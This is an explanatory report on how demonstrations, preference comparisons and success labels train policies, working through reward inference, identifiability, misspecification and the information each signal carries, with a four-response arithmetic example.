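# Demonstrations, preference comparisons and success labels as training signals for policies

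## What demonstrations, preference pairs and success labels are

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Chatbots and many robots run on policies, which are usually neural networks trained on some signal of what good behaviour looks like. Three kinds of signal are common. A demonstration is an example of an expert doing the task, which the policy learns to follow. A preference pair is two attempts at the same task, with a judge's choice of the better one. A success label is a 1 or 0 that records whether a finished attempt succeeded, as checked by a person or a program.

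Language-model developers often use demonstrations, preference pairs and success labels in turn. According to Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, began with about a million example responses, went on to about a million preference pairs, and finished with a small run of reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts whose answers a program could check. The stages use different data and apparently different mathematics, but some researchers treat them as one supervised learning problem. If the signals are interchangeable, it makes sense for developers with a data budget to buy the cheapest. Whether they are interchangeable depends a good deal on what "one problem" means.

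### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, it consists of a prompt and the whole response. The model writes the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point the policy gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.20. One can treat each token as an action or the entire response as a single action. Both descriptions are correct, but the three signals apply at different levels, so it helps to keep track of which description is in use.

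For a robot arm, *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. The policy receives camera images, the arm's joint angles and an instruction in words. It outputs seven numbers, six for the change in the hand's position and orientation and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras deliver a new scene, and the policy acts again until the task succeeds or time runs out. Here the physical world helps to determine the trajectory, and its share shows in the formula for a trajectory's probability. For an attempt of two steps the formula is

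$$\Pr(\text{trajectory})=P(s_1)\times\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\times\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\times P(s_3\mid s_2,a_2)$$

The letter $s$ stands for a situation and $a$ for an action. $P(s_1)$ is the probability of the starting situation, and each later $P$ factor is the environment's probability of moving to the next situation. Each $\pi$ factor is the policy's probability for the action it takes, and training changes only $\pi$. Each additional step in an attempt adds one more $\pi$ factor and one more $P$ factor.

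A reward is a number that measures how well things are going, and reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to collect as much reward as possible. Some rewards arrive at every step. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends. Rewards that arrive this rarely are called sparse, and the success label is the most common kind. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) points out that sparse rewards are easy to design but hard to learn from because feedback is infrequent.

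The data also differ in whose behaviour they record. On-policy data are trajectories sampled from the policy now being trained. Offline data are trajectories collected beforehand, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, uses "offline" only for training that involves no further interaction with the environment. Demonstrations are mostly offline, and success labels mostly go to on-policy attempts. One exception comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which runs its best current policy and has a human operator take over when the robot makes a mistake. The operator's corrections are demonstrations that start from situations the policy brought about. Preference pairs can be used with offline or on-policy data. A team can train the policy directly on a fixed set of pairs, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats the pairs as a classification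 problem. Or it can use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then score the current policy's responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open language-model recipe, uses a reward model in this way.

### Who produces each signal, and what it leaves open

The expert behind a demonstration may be a person typing a model answer, an operator steering a robot arm by remote control, or another model. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, started from about ten thousand examples, mostly written by people, whereas Tülu 3 used a million, mostly written by other models. Every action in a demonstration provides a training signal. For a language model, each token in the response is a target, and training raises its log-probability. Language-model engineers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and roboticists call it behaviour cloning. A demonstration doesn't grade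 alternative responses, which might have been just as good or much worse, and it doesn't cover situations the expert never encountered.

A preference judgement ranks two trajectories without scoring either one, so the preferred trajectory may still be poor. It also doesn't record how much better that trajectory is. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Robometer* that order alone determines a reward only up to a monotone transformation, meaning that any rescaling that keeps the order fits the comparisons equally well. And because the judge compares whole attempts, the label doesn't show which steps made the difference. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats identifying those steps as the key challenge for this kind of learning.

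How much a comparison reveals also depends on which two trajectories the judge sees. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) illustrate this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* with a small grid that has a rug and a goal square. A person compares a path across the rug with a path around it, and picks the path around it. That choice rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration on the same grid does give information about the goal, because the demonstrator chose a path that reached it when other available paths did not.

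A verifier, which may be a program, a person or a model, assigns a success label to one finished trajectory. For mathematics problems, the verifier is often a fixed set of rules that checks the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a training stage that uses such labels on two collections of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and on prompts with instructions that a program can check. The label does not indicate which of several hundred actions caused the outcome, how close a failure came to success, whether one success was better than another, or what would have worked instead.

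It is safer to distinguish demonstrations, preference pairs and success labels by what they attach to than by who judges. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts the training stages by judge: preference tuning uses a learned judge, and verifiable rewards use a program. This fairly describes current language-model practice but is a poor definition, because people can supply success labels and programs can generate preferences. Liang and colleagues, for example, built preference comparisons from over a million robot and human trajectories without further human annotation, partly by pairing an expert's demonstration with a failed attempt at the same instruction.

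### One question with four responses

From here on, this report uses one small example. Suppose a policy is asked how many minutes there are in 2.5 hours and can give only four responses. Response a gives the correct answer, 150, and explains clearly that 2.5 times 60 is 150. Response b also reaches 150, but by a rambling route. Response c gives 125, a plausible mistake that comes from reading 2.5 hours as two hours and five minutes. Response d is nonsense.

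| Response | Quality | Policy's probability | Demonstration | Preference pair | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | correct, clear | 0.10 | the example given | preferred | 1 |
| b | correct, clumsy | 0.20 | – | rejected | 1 |
| c | wrong, plausible | 0.50 | – | – | 0 |
| d | nonsense | 0.20 | – | – | 0 |

The policy's pass rate, meaning the probability that its response succeeds, is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Its likeliest response is the plausible mistake.

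The table shows what each signal leaves out. The demonstration singles out a but doesn't distinguish b, a correct answer, from nonsense. The preference separates a from b, but it gives no information about c, the response that the policy gives half the time. As in the rug example, both responses in the pair reach the goal. The success labels do count against c, but they don't distinguish the clear answer from the clumsy one, or the plausible mistake from gibberish.

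### Three claims inside "one supervised problem"

Calling the three signals one supervised problem may mean that they are all evidence about one reward function. On this view, the expert's example, the judge's choice and the verifier's label each give partial, perhaps noisy, information about the same standard of good and bad. Jeon and colleagues formalize this idea by treating every signal as a person's choice from some set of options. If the four responses a, b, c and d have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the verifier passes any response with a reward of 2 or more, then all the entries in the table are consistent with one reward function. But if the label itself is the reward, a and b both earn exactly 1, and the reward doesn't explain why the judge chose a over b. So the signals can share a reward function as long as the label is treated as partial information about the reward rather than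 as the reward itself.

A different claim is that all the signals can train a policy through one loss or one update. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) argue this for rewards in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. They split reinforcement learning into two alternating jobs, finding good data and fitting the policy to them. When the data are held fixed, the fitting job is behaviour cloning, up to a constant. In the example, an engineer could sample responses, keep those labelled 1, and raise their log-probability exactly as if an expert had written them. (A later section computes such updates for all three signals.) The result concerns the form of one step, so two procedures can run the same update on different data and finish with different policies. The objective that the two jobs share is also a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward, rather than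 the expected reward itself. Eysenbach and colleagues note that, outside imitation learning, getting good data is the hard part.

The phrase can also mean that one signal can be converted into another. Engineers often do this, but each conversion either loses information or adds an assumption. An engineer can turn success labels into preference pairs by ranking each success above each failure. The four labels then yield a over c, a over d, b over c and b over d, but not a over b, which is the only judgement the human judge supplied. Converting preference pairs into success labels is worse, because if an engineer marks the winner of each pair as a success and the loser as a failure, b gets a 0 although it is correct.

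Turning a policy's successes into demonstrations is a standard step. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, the developers filtered responses from a partly trained version to help build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. But the policy in the example produces b, the clumsy answer, twice as often as a, the clear one. About two-thirds of the answers in a set of its successes would therefore be clumsy, whereas the expert's set contains only clear ones. Turning demonstrations into success labels also takes some care. Liang and colleagues marked the last frame of each expert video as a success and the earlier frames as not yet successful. Some operators had kept recording after the task was finished, so the team had to sample ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended.

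### Given targets and data that depend on the learner

Supervised learning starts from inputs paired with correct outputs. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, list the usual assumptions: the inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, a teacher or a process assigns the outputs, and the learner tries to predict the outputs for new inputs from the same distribution. Demonstrations fit this description, with the prompt as the input and the expert's response as the correct output. In reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto write in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the learner "is not told which actions to take" and has to find out by trying them.

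Barto and Dietterich ask whether converting one kind of problem into the other could remove this difference. Any supervised learning problem can easily be turned into a reinforcement learning problem by giving larger rewards for smaller losses, though there is no point in doing so. They hold that there is in general no way to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one, partly because the goals differ. The goal of supervised learning is to predict well across all inputs, while the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the action with the highest reward, and a model that predicts well overall can still be a bad guide to which action that is.

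A network can predict success labels with lower error and still give its highest score to a wrong response. Suppose the labels of a, b, c and d are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and one network predicts 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Its average squared error is (0.25 + 0.64 + 0.01 + 0)/4 = 0.225, and its top-scoring response is a. Another network predicts 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0. Its error is lower, at (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.64 + 0)/4 = 0.205, but its top-scoring response is c, the plausible mistake. Success labels are good supervised targets for a network that predicts success, but they aren't by themselves targets for a policy.

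The other obstacle is that the learner's own behaviour determines which data exist. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a car that learns to steer from a human driver. The human stays in the lane, so the training data include no situations in which the wheels are off the road. One steering error can put the car off the road, where it has no example to follow. This can happen even if the learned policy is right 99.99% of the time in the situations the human encountered.

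With language models this obstacle is smaller but still there. The prompts usually come from a fixed dataset, and the response to one prompt does not determine the next prompt, so the prompts have the fixed distribution that supervised learning assumes. But the verifier cannot label every possible response to a prompt. The table above does so only because the example has four, and a real model has far too many to list. In on-policy training, the verifier labels only the responses that the policy produces. Four samples from the example policy will all be wrong with probability 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 0.24, which leaves the engineer with four labels of 0 and no correct response to imitate. The demonstration supplies response a however unlikely the policy is to write it.

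Barto and Dietterich's "no" and Eysenbach and colleagues' "yes" are therefore compatible. Fitting the policy to a collected batch of responses and labels can be ordinary supervised learning, but the next batch depends on the fitted policy.

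## Reading all three signals as evidence about one reward function

Demonstrations, preferences and success labels can all be evidence about one reward function, but only if the engineer assumes something about how the reward affects what people do. For example, the engineer can infer that an expert's response probably has a high reward only by assuming that experts tend to write good responses. Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. They apply one assumption to all of them, called reward-rational choice, which is that people are more likely to pick an option the higher its reward.

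### From a choice to a likelihood

To use this assumption, an engineer lists the choice set, meaning the options the person could have picked, and then specifies a grounding, a function that maps each option to a trajectory. The grounding is necessary because only trajectories have rewards, while a person's options may be sentences or the press of an off switch. The probability of choosing option $c^*$ is then proportional to the exponential of rationality times reward:

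$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, $\psi$ the grounding, $\mathcal{C}$ the choice set and $\beta$ the person's rationality. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and at very large $\beta$ they almost always pick the best option. Only the product of $\beta$ and $r$ appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

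This is called the Boltzmann model, and psychologists and economists use it too. Jeon and colleagues justify it with an argument about people who settle for good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the most entropy, so it assumes nothing else about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

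For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the expert could have produced, and the grounding leaves each one as it is. With the four responses to the question about 2.5 hours, the likelihood of demonstrating a is

$$P(\text{demonstrate } a)=\frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{e^{\beta r(a)}+e^{\beta r(b)}+e^{\beta r(c)}+e^{\beta r(d)}}$$

For a preference, the choice set contains only the two trajectories on show. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\beta r(a)}$ gives

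$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r(a)-r(b))}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, the most common assumption in preference learning.

The interpretation is less obvious when a person gives a robot +1 or −1 for what it just did. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward and punish relative to what they expected of the robot. So they ground +1 to the trajectory the robot took and −1 to the trajectory the person expected, which gives $P(+1)=\sigma(\beta\,(r(\text{taken})-r(\text{expected})))$. A +1 is then a preference for the robot's actual trajectory over the expected one.

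### A worked update with three candidate rewards

Suppose an engineer considers three equally likely reward functions for the 2.5-hours question. R1 rewards correctness alone, giving 1 to a and b and 0 to c and d. R2 adds a point for clarity, so a gets 2, b gets 1, and c and d get 0. R3 rewards answers that look right at a glance, giving 1 to a and c and 0 to b and d. The rationality parameter is 1.

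The engineer then receives one signal of each kind. An expert demonstrates a, a judge prefers a to b, and a verifier gives b a success label. For the label, suppose that a response passes with probability $\sigma(r-0.5)$, so that a reward of 1 passes 62% of the time and a reward of 0 passes 38% of the time. Bayes' rule says to multiply the likelihoods and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. (Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent of each other once the reward function is fixed.)

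| Reward function | Demonstration of a | a preferred to b | Success label on b | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| R2 (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.610 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.278 | 0.564 |
| R3 (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.366 | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.101 | 0.205 |

Each signal leaves a different pair of candidates tied. The demonstration can't separate R1 from R3, because both give a reward of 1 to a and to exactly one other response. The preference can't separate R2 from R3, because both put a one point above b. The label can't separate R1 from R2, because both give b a reward of 1. With only the demonstration and the preference, R3 is at 0.298 and R1 at 0.204, so a function that rewards a plausible wrong answer is ahead of one that rewards correct answers. The label on b corrects this by reversing the order.

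The engineer's conclusions depend heavily on the noise in the model. Jeon and colleagues describe a simpler version for highly rational people, in which a choice means only that the chosen option has at least as high a reward as the alternatives. Ties are allowed, so all three candidates satisfy this condition for both the demonstration and the preference, and the engineer would learn nothing from either.

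The success label in this example differs slightly from Jeon and colleagues' reward-or-punish signal. The verifier compares every response with a fixed standard of 0.5, whereas their person compares it with an expected trajectory, whose reward depends on the candidate reward function. If the person expected a, then a +1 for b has likelihoods 0.5, 0.269 and 0.269 under R1, R2 and R3. The signal now separates R1 from R2, but no longer separates R2 from R3. A fixed standard seems to better describe a program that checks answers, and an expectation may better describe a human grader.

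A success label judged against a fixed standard also carries information about the absolute level of the reward. Adding 1 to every reward in R1 leaves the likelihoods of the demonstration and the preference unchanged, but raises the likelihood of the label on b from 0.622 to 0.818.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an engineer can get the choice set of a demonstration wrong, because nobody observes which alternatives the expert had in mind. If the expert considered only a and b, the demonstration is the same evidence as the preference. The posterior then becomes 0.226, 0.482 and 0.292, and R3 is again more probable than R1.

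Their tests are small. In a case study with a robot arm, they started from 1,371 candidate weightings of efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. After one hand-written reward, one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right motion in both training and both test environments. In their grid experiments with simulated feedback, demonstrations were the most useful early on and comparisons later.

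### What unlimited data cannot determine

More signals would sharpen the posterior in the example, but some reward functions predict the same data, and no amount of that data can separate them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identify these reward functions for each source of data. By their condition, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

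In the example, a has the highest reward under all three candidate reward functions, though it ties with b under R1 and with c under R3. An engineer who only wants a good answer to this question can train the policy towards a without determining which reward function is right. The ambiguity matters if the policy has to choose between b and c, because b has the higher reward under R1 and R2, while c, the wrong answer, has the higher reward under R3.

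Trajectories with several steps bring a further ambiguity, called potential shaping. It assigns each situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where the discount $\gamma$ multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose a robot grasps a cup and then lifts it, with $\gamma=0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 2 when the gripper holds the cup on the table and 0 at the start and end. The reward for grasping rises by 1.8 and the reward for lifting falls by 2. After discounting, the total changes by 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. Judges who compare whole attempts by their totals would make the same choices under both reward functions, so we can't tell from their choices whether the grasp or the lift earned the reward.

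The main results of Skalse and colleagues are as follows.

| Unlimited data of one kind | What remains undetermined | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfectly rational expert | Nearly everything except which actions are best in the situations the expert visits | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational expert | The level of the total reward, its division among steps, and its division among the possible results of one action | Yes |
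| Comparisons of whole trajectories with Boltzmann noise | The division of reward among steps, and a constant added to every total | Yes |
| Comparisons without noise | In addition, at least the scale of the rewards | Not always |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because the rate at which a noisy judge prefers a to b, say 73% of the time, reveals how far apart their rewards are. A perfect judge prefers a every time, whether the gap is large or tiny. The size of the gap matters when chance affects outcomes. Suppose one action always produces b, and another produces a or c with equal probability. If the rewards for a, b and c are 3, 1 and 0, the second action has an expected reward of 1.5, which is better than b's reward of 1. If the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0, its expected reward is 0.75, which is worse. A perfect judge ranks the three responses identically in both cases.

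Skalse and colleagues don't discuss success labels, but the same reasoning applies. If a verifier is noisy as the example assumes, the long-run frequency with which a response passes determines its reward exactly. A program that checks answers usually gives a response the same label every time, so the label shows only whether the response meets the standard. Unlimited labels of that kind would rule out R3 but would never distinguish R1 from R2.

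Success labels can show whether a response is good enough to use, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't. Those comparisons only give information about differences in reward, so all the rewards for a prompt could be higher or lower by an unknown constant. This constant doesn't affect which response is best, but it does affect whether the best response is good enough.

The "yes" entries in the table hold only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for X and 0 for Y average 0.5, and so do rewards of 0 for X and 1 for Y, so a Boltzmann-rational expert would behave identically under both. If in deployment the action leads to X 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally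 that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the data perfectly can assign any expected reward. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome as well as with the action itself.

### Which feedback constrains the reward across environments

Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments as a remedy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this well. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right answer selects data that lets a learner infer it from as few examples as possible. Here the answer is a set of weights on known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava. The feedback is noiseless, so each comparison rules out every set of weights that would reverse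 it. The volume of the weights that remain measures the ambiguity.

In one small grid, five demonstrations left less ambiguity about the reward function than five comparisons, five corrections or five emergency stops. A demonstration constrains the reward weights once for every alternative action the expert passed over, while a comparison constrains them only once. Comparisons had roughly caught up by 15 to 20 queries, and with unlimited queries they provably leave the least ambiguity of the four. Demonstrations show that the best trajectories beat others from the same starting point. A judge can make all those comparisons and can also rank two poor trajectories, which an expert who demonstrates only the best behaviour never does.

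The argument rests on the assumption that a demonstrated trajectory is the best one available from its starting point. That is reasonable in Larian and colleagues' experiments, where each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, the best action can still turn out badly, and noise-free comparisons have the gambling problem described above. So the ranking of feedback types probably shouldn't be applied to such environments without checking.

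Larian and colleagues' result about environments applies to all four kinds of feedback. If no trajectory in a room can touch lava, then no demonstration or comparison made there depends on the weight for lava. More generally, they prove that if a second environment allows differences between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, then even unlimited feedback from the first cannot rule out some wrong weights that feedback from the second would.

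They turned this into an algorithm that picks the environments exposing the most new constraints and then picks feedback within them. They tested it on 50 plain grids and 50 grids with lava, holding out a fifth of each. They measured regret, the reward lost by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. On the held-out grids, regret was zero for plain grids and close to zero for lava grids with every kind of feedback. Random selection with the same budget did worse. The algorithm needed fewer environments with demonstrations than with comparisons, averaging 4.3 versus 6.3 for plain grids and 5.5 versus 7.5 for lava grids.

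Under random selection in the lava grids, emergency stops did better than comparisons because two randomly chosen trajectories often had the same outcome on the feature that mattered most, contact with lava. The two paths in the rug example had the same problem. The experiments didn't include success labels, and the teacher knew the true weights, which a real engineer doesn't know. An engineer can still follow the advice to vary the environment, but can't use the exact selection procedure without those weights.

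### When people do not choose as the formula assumes

All of these results assume that the model of human choice is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be entirely right, so it is important to know how much error a slightly wrong one causes. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually demonstrations. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) derive exactly how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. One consequence, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is that the Boltzmann model identifies the right set of best policies only if people take the best actions most often.

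With unlimited demonstrations and a rationality of 1, the inferred reward of each of the four responses is the logarithm of how often experts write it, plus a constant. If half the experts make the plausible mistake and write c, and the others divide their answers among a, b and d, c gets the highest inferred reward. Collecting more demonstrations from the same experts only makes the engineer more confident in the mistake.

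Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if experts write nonsense once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, their behaviour has barely changed, but under the Boltzmann model the inferred reward for nonsense falls by the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. A response twice as common as another has an inferred reward only 0.69 higher. This error may be harmless, since d stays at the bottom either way, but it is more worrying if an engineer later uses the reward function to weigh rare failures against ordinary differences in quality.

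Preferences have the same weakness. Suppose R1 is the true reward function, but judges habitually favour tidy writing and so prefer a to b in 73 of 100 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model makes those choices about 59,000 times as likely under R2 or R3 as under R1. The engineer would conclude with near certainty that R1 is wrong, even though tidiness is not part of the reward. The model also assumes that judges compare the rewards that trajectories collect, rather than the quality of the decisions in them.

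Jeon and colleagues tested one such error in a simulated grid with lava, where a simulated person could either switch the robot off or correct its path. One learner treated the choice between the two as further evidence, inferring that a person who switched the robot off when they could have corrected it thought the corrections were worse. This learner ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored the choice. But when the simulated person chose between the two at random, assuming a deliberate choice led to high regret. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who turn out to be poor at choosing the kind of feedback.

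A more basic objection is that there may be no single reward function to find. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, consider judges who care about several things, such as speed and safety in driving, and decline to rank two trajectories when each is better in one respect. Engineers commonly discard such pairs as noise. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent them, because a probability of one half means that the two trajectories are equally good, not that each is better in a different respect.

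Drago and colleagues let judges answer "incomparable" and infer a separate reward for each objective. This makes training harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss (one without misleading local minima). There is also usually no single best policy, only a set of policies that trade off the objectives differently. One reward function is a reasonable simplification for a question with a checkable answer. I expect it to fit less well where judges weigh helpfulness against caution.

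### Learning the link between behaviour and reward

As Schwarzer and colleagues note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that one cannot, in general, infer both the reward function and the model of choice from behaviour alone. Many combinations of a reward function and a way of acting on it produce identical behaviour, so someone has to supply the model or extra data.

In a paper accepted for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Schwarzer and colleagues use extra data in place of a hand-written model of how people choose. For each of a set of training tasks with known rewards, they collect some behaviour and some situations labelled with their rewards. One network turns the behaviour into a summary of the task. Another takes that summary and a situation and predicts the situation's reward. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions. For a new task, the networks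 need behaviour but no reward labels.

This is supervised learning in Barto and Dietterich's sense, with rewards rather than actions as the targets. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the predictions approach the average reward given the behaviour, and that a policy optimal for those predictions does as well as the behaviour allows. They assume that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best fit, and that people behave on new tasks as they did on the training tasks.

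The method can use behaviour that the Boltzmann model would badly misinterpret. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but in the "demonstrations" the arm only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, against 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. A consistently wrong demonstrator did less harm than a noisy one, because a network can learn to correct for a consistent error.

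The method needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations. When the demonstrations circled around the wrong position, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 with the full data to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task. The score on a simpler reaching task fell less, from 0.93 to 0.50. When the labelled situations did not cover places that a policy might explore, some inferred rewards had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

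The demonstrations came from scripts and the rewards from a simulator, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people, whose true rewards are much harder to label. The supervised part produces a reward function, and Schwarzer and colleagues still ran reinforcement learning for 5 to 10 million steps to get each policy from it.

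## How much one example of each signal teaches and costs

Developers pay for every example, so it matters how much a single demonstration, comparison or success label teaches. The usual way to compare them is to count bits of information. An event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

### Counting bits

A success label has two possible values, so it gives at most one bit on average, and less if the result is predictable. At a pass rate of $p$, the average is the label's entropy:

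$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A success label carries at most 1 bit of information on average. It reaches that limit at a pass rate of 50% but carries only 0.08 bits at 1%, where almost every label is the expected 0. A preference also has two possible values, so the same limit applies. A demonstration has no such limit. A response to which the policy gave a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits, and long responses are usually far less probable than that.

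*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens in an example, while policy-gradient methods provide a roughly constant amount per attempt. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the log-probability of a sampled response according to its reward. The loss on language-model data is typically around one bit per token, so a demonstration of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 bits, compared with at most one bit from a success label.

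The update from one attempt is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by the advantage, a single number that measures how much better the reward was than expected. The gradient depends only on the policy and the attempt, so all the information the update carries about an unknown reward function comes from the advantage. If the advantage has $B$ possible values, that is at most $\log_2 B$ bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, that gave it at most 5.3 million bits, about as many as 5,300 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens would provide at one bit per token.

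Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could learn more from each attempt. Some of the researchers' replies in *sft v rl* (2025) raise other objections. Susan Zhang points out that rewards for intermediate steps would add bits. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a label confirming a very rare solution should change the policy more than one confirming a common one. The entropy formula supports this. At a 1% pass rate, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.01, and the average is low only because successes are so rare.

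In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blogger tested the claim on simple networks that had to memorize a number between 1 and N. Training on the number itself took 2 episodes whether N was 10, 100 or 500, while training with a reward only for an exact guess took 19, 129 and 599. The post attributes the gap at N = 100 to the number carrying 6.6 bits and the reward 1 bit, but that would make supervised learning about 7 times faster, and it was about 65 times faster. The low pass rate accounts for most of the difference, because the reward for a guess with a 1% chance of being right carries 0.08 bits rather than 1. Seven yes-or-no answers would be enough if the learner could ask questions such as whether the number was above 50, but a policy gets an answer only about the response it has just produced. The blogger's attempt to repeat the test with language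 models failed, with only 3 of 120 runs converging.

### Bits about the goal

An example with more bits isn't necessarily more useful, because many of the bits may have little to do with the goal. For a demonstration we can separate them exactly. If the policy's pass rate is $p$ and it gives a correct response $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$, then

$$-\log_2\pi(y)=-\log_2 p+\log_2\frac{p}{\pi(y)}$$

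The $-\log_2 p$ on the right is the surprise of seeing any success, and the remainder is the surprise of seeing this particular one. For response a to the 2.5-hours question, the sum is 3.32 = 1.74 + 1.58. The 1.58 bits are useful here because they favour the clear answer over the clumsy one. But if the expert's answer had 500 tokens at one bit each, with the same pass rate, only 1.74 of the 500 bits would concern correctness. The rest would concern wording, layout and choice of method. A success label at that pass rate gives only 0.88 bits, all about correctness.

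In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with very few trainable parameters. With 13, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it to 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. They argue that features of an attempt that lead to success correlate with the reward, while irrelevant variation cancels out over many samples. A demonstration comes without a reward, so the network has to store both its useful and useless features.

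This experiment measures how large a change each signal requires, not how many examples it needs. The reinforcement learning runs used about 90,000 labelled attempts (7,500 problems, four samples each, three passes). Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems before, which could make a tiny change sufficient.

Noise adds irrelevant variation to comparisons and labels too. In the earlier example with three candidate reward functions, one preference or label gives on average only about 0.04 bits of information about which candidate is right, and one demonstration gives about 0.1 bits.

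### When no attempt succeeds

Success labels can't reinforce a correct response until the policy produces one. The chance that eight attempts include at least one success is $1-(1-p)^8$.

| Pass rate | Average bits in a success label | Bits about correctness in a demonstration | Chance of a success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 | 57.0% |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.74 | 94.2% |
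| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | almost 100% |

At a pass rate of 1%, a developer needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Success labels are most informative when the pass rate is around 50%, which is one reason some training methods weight tasks by pass rate.

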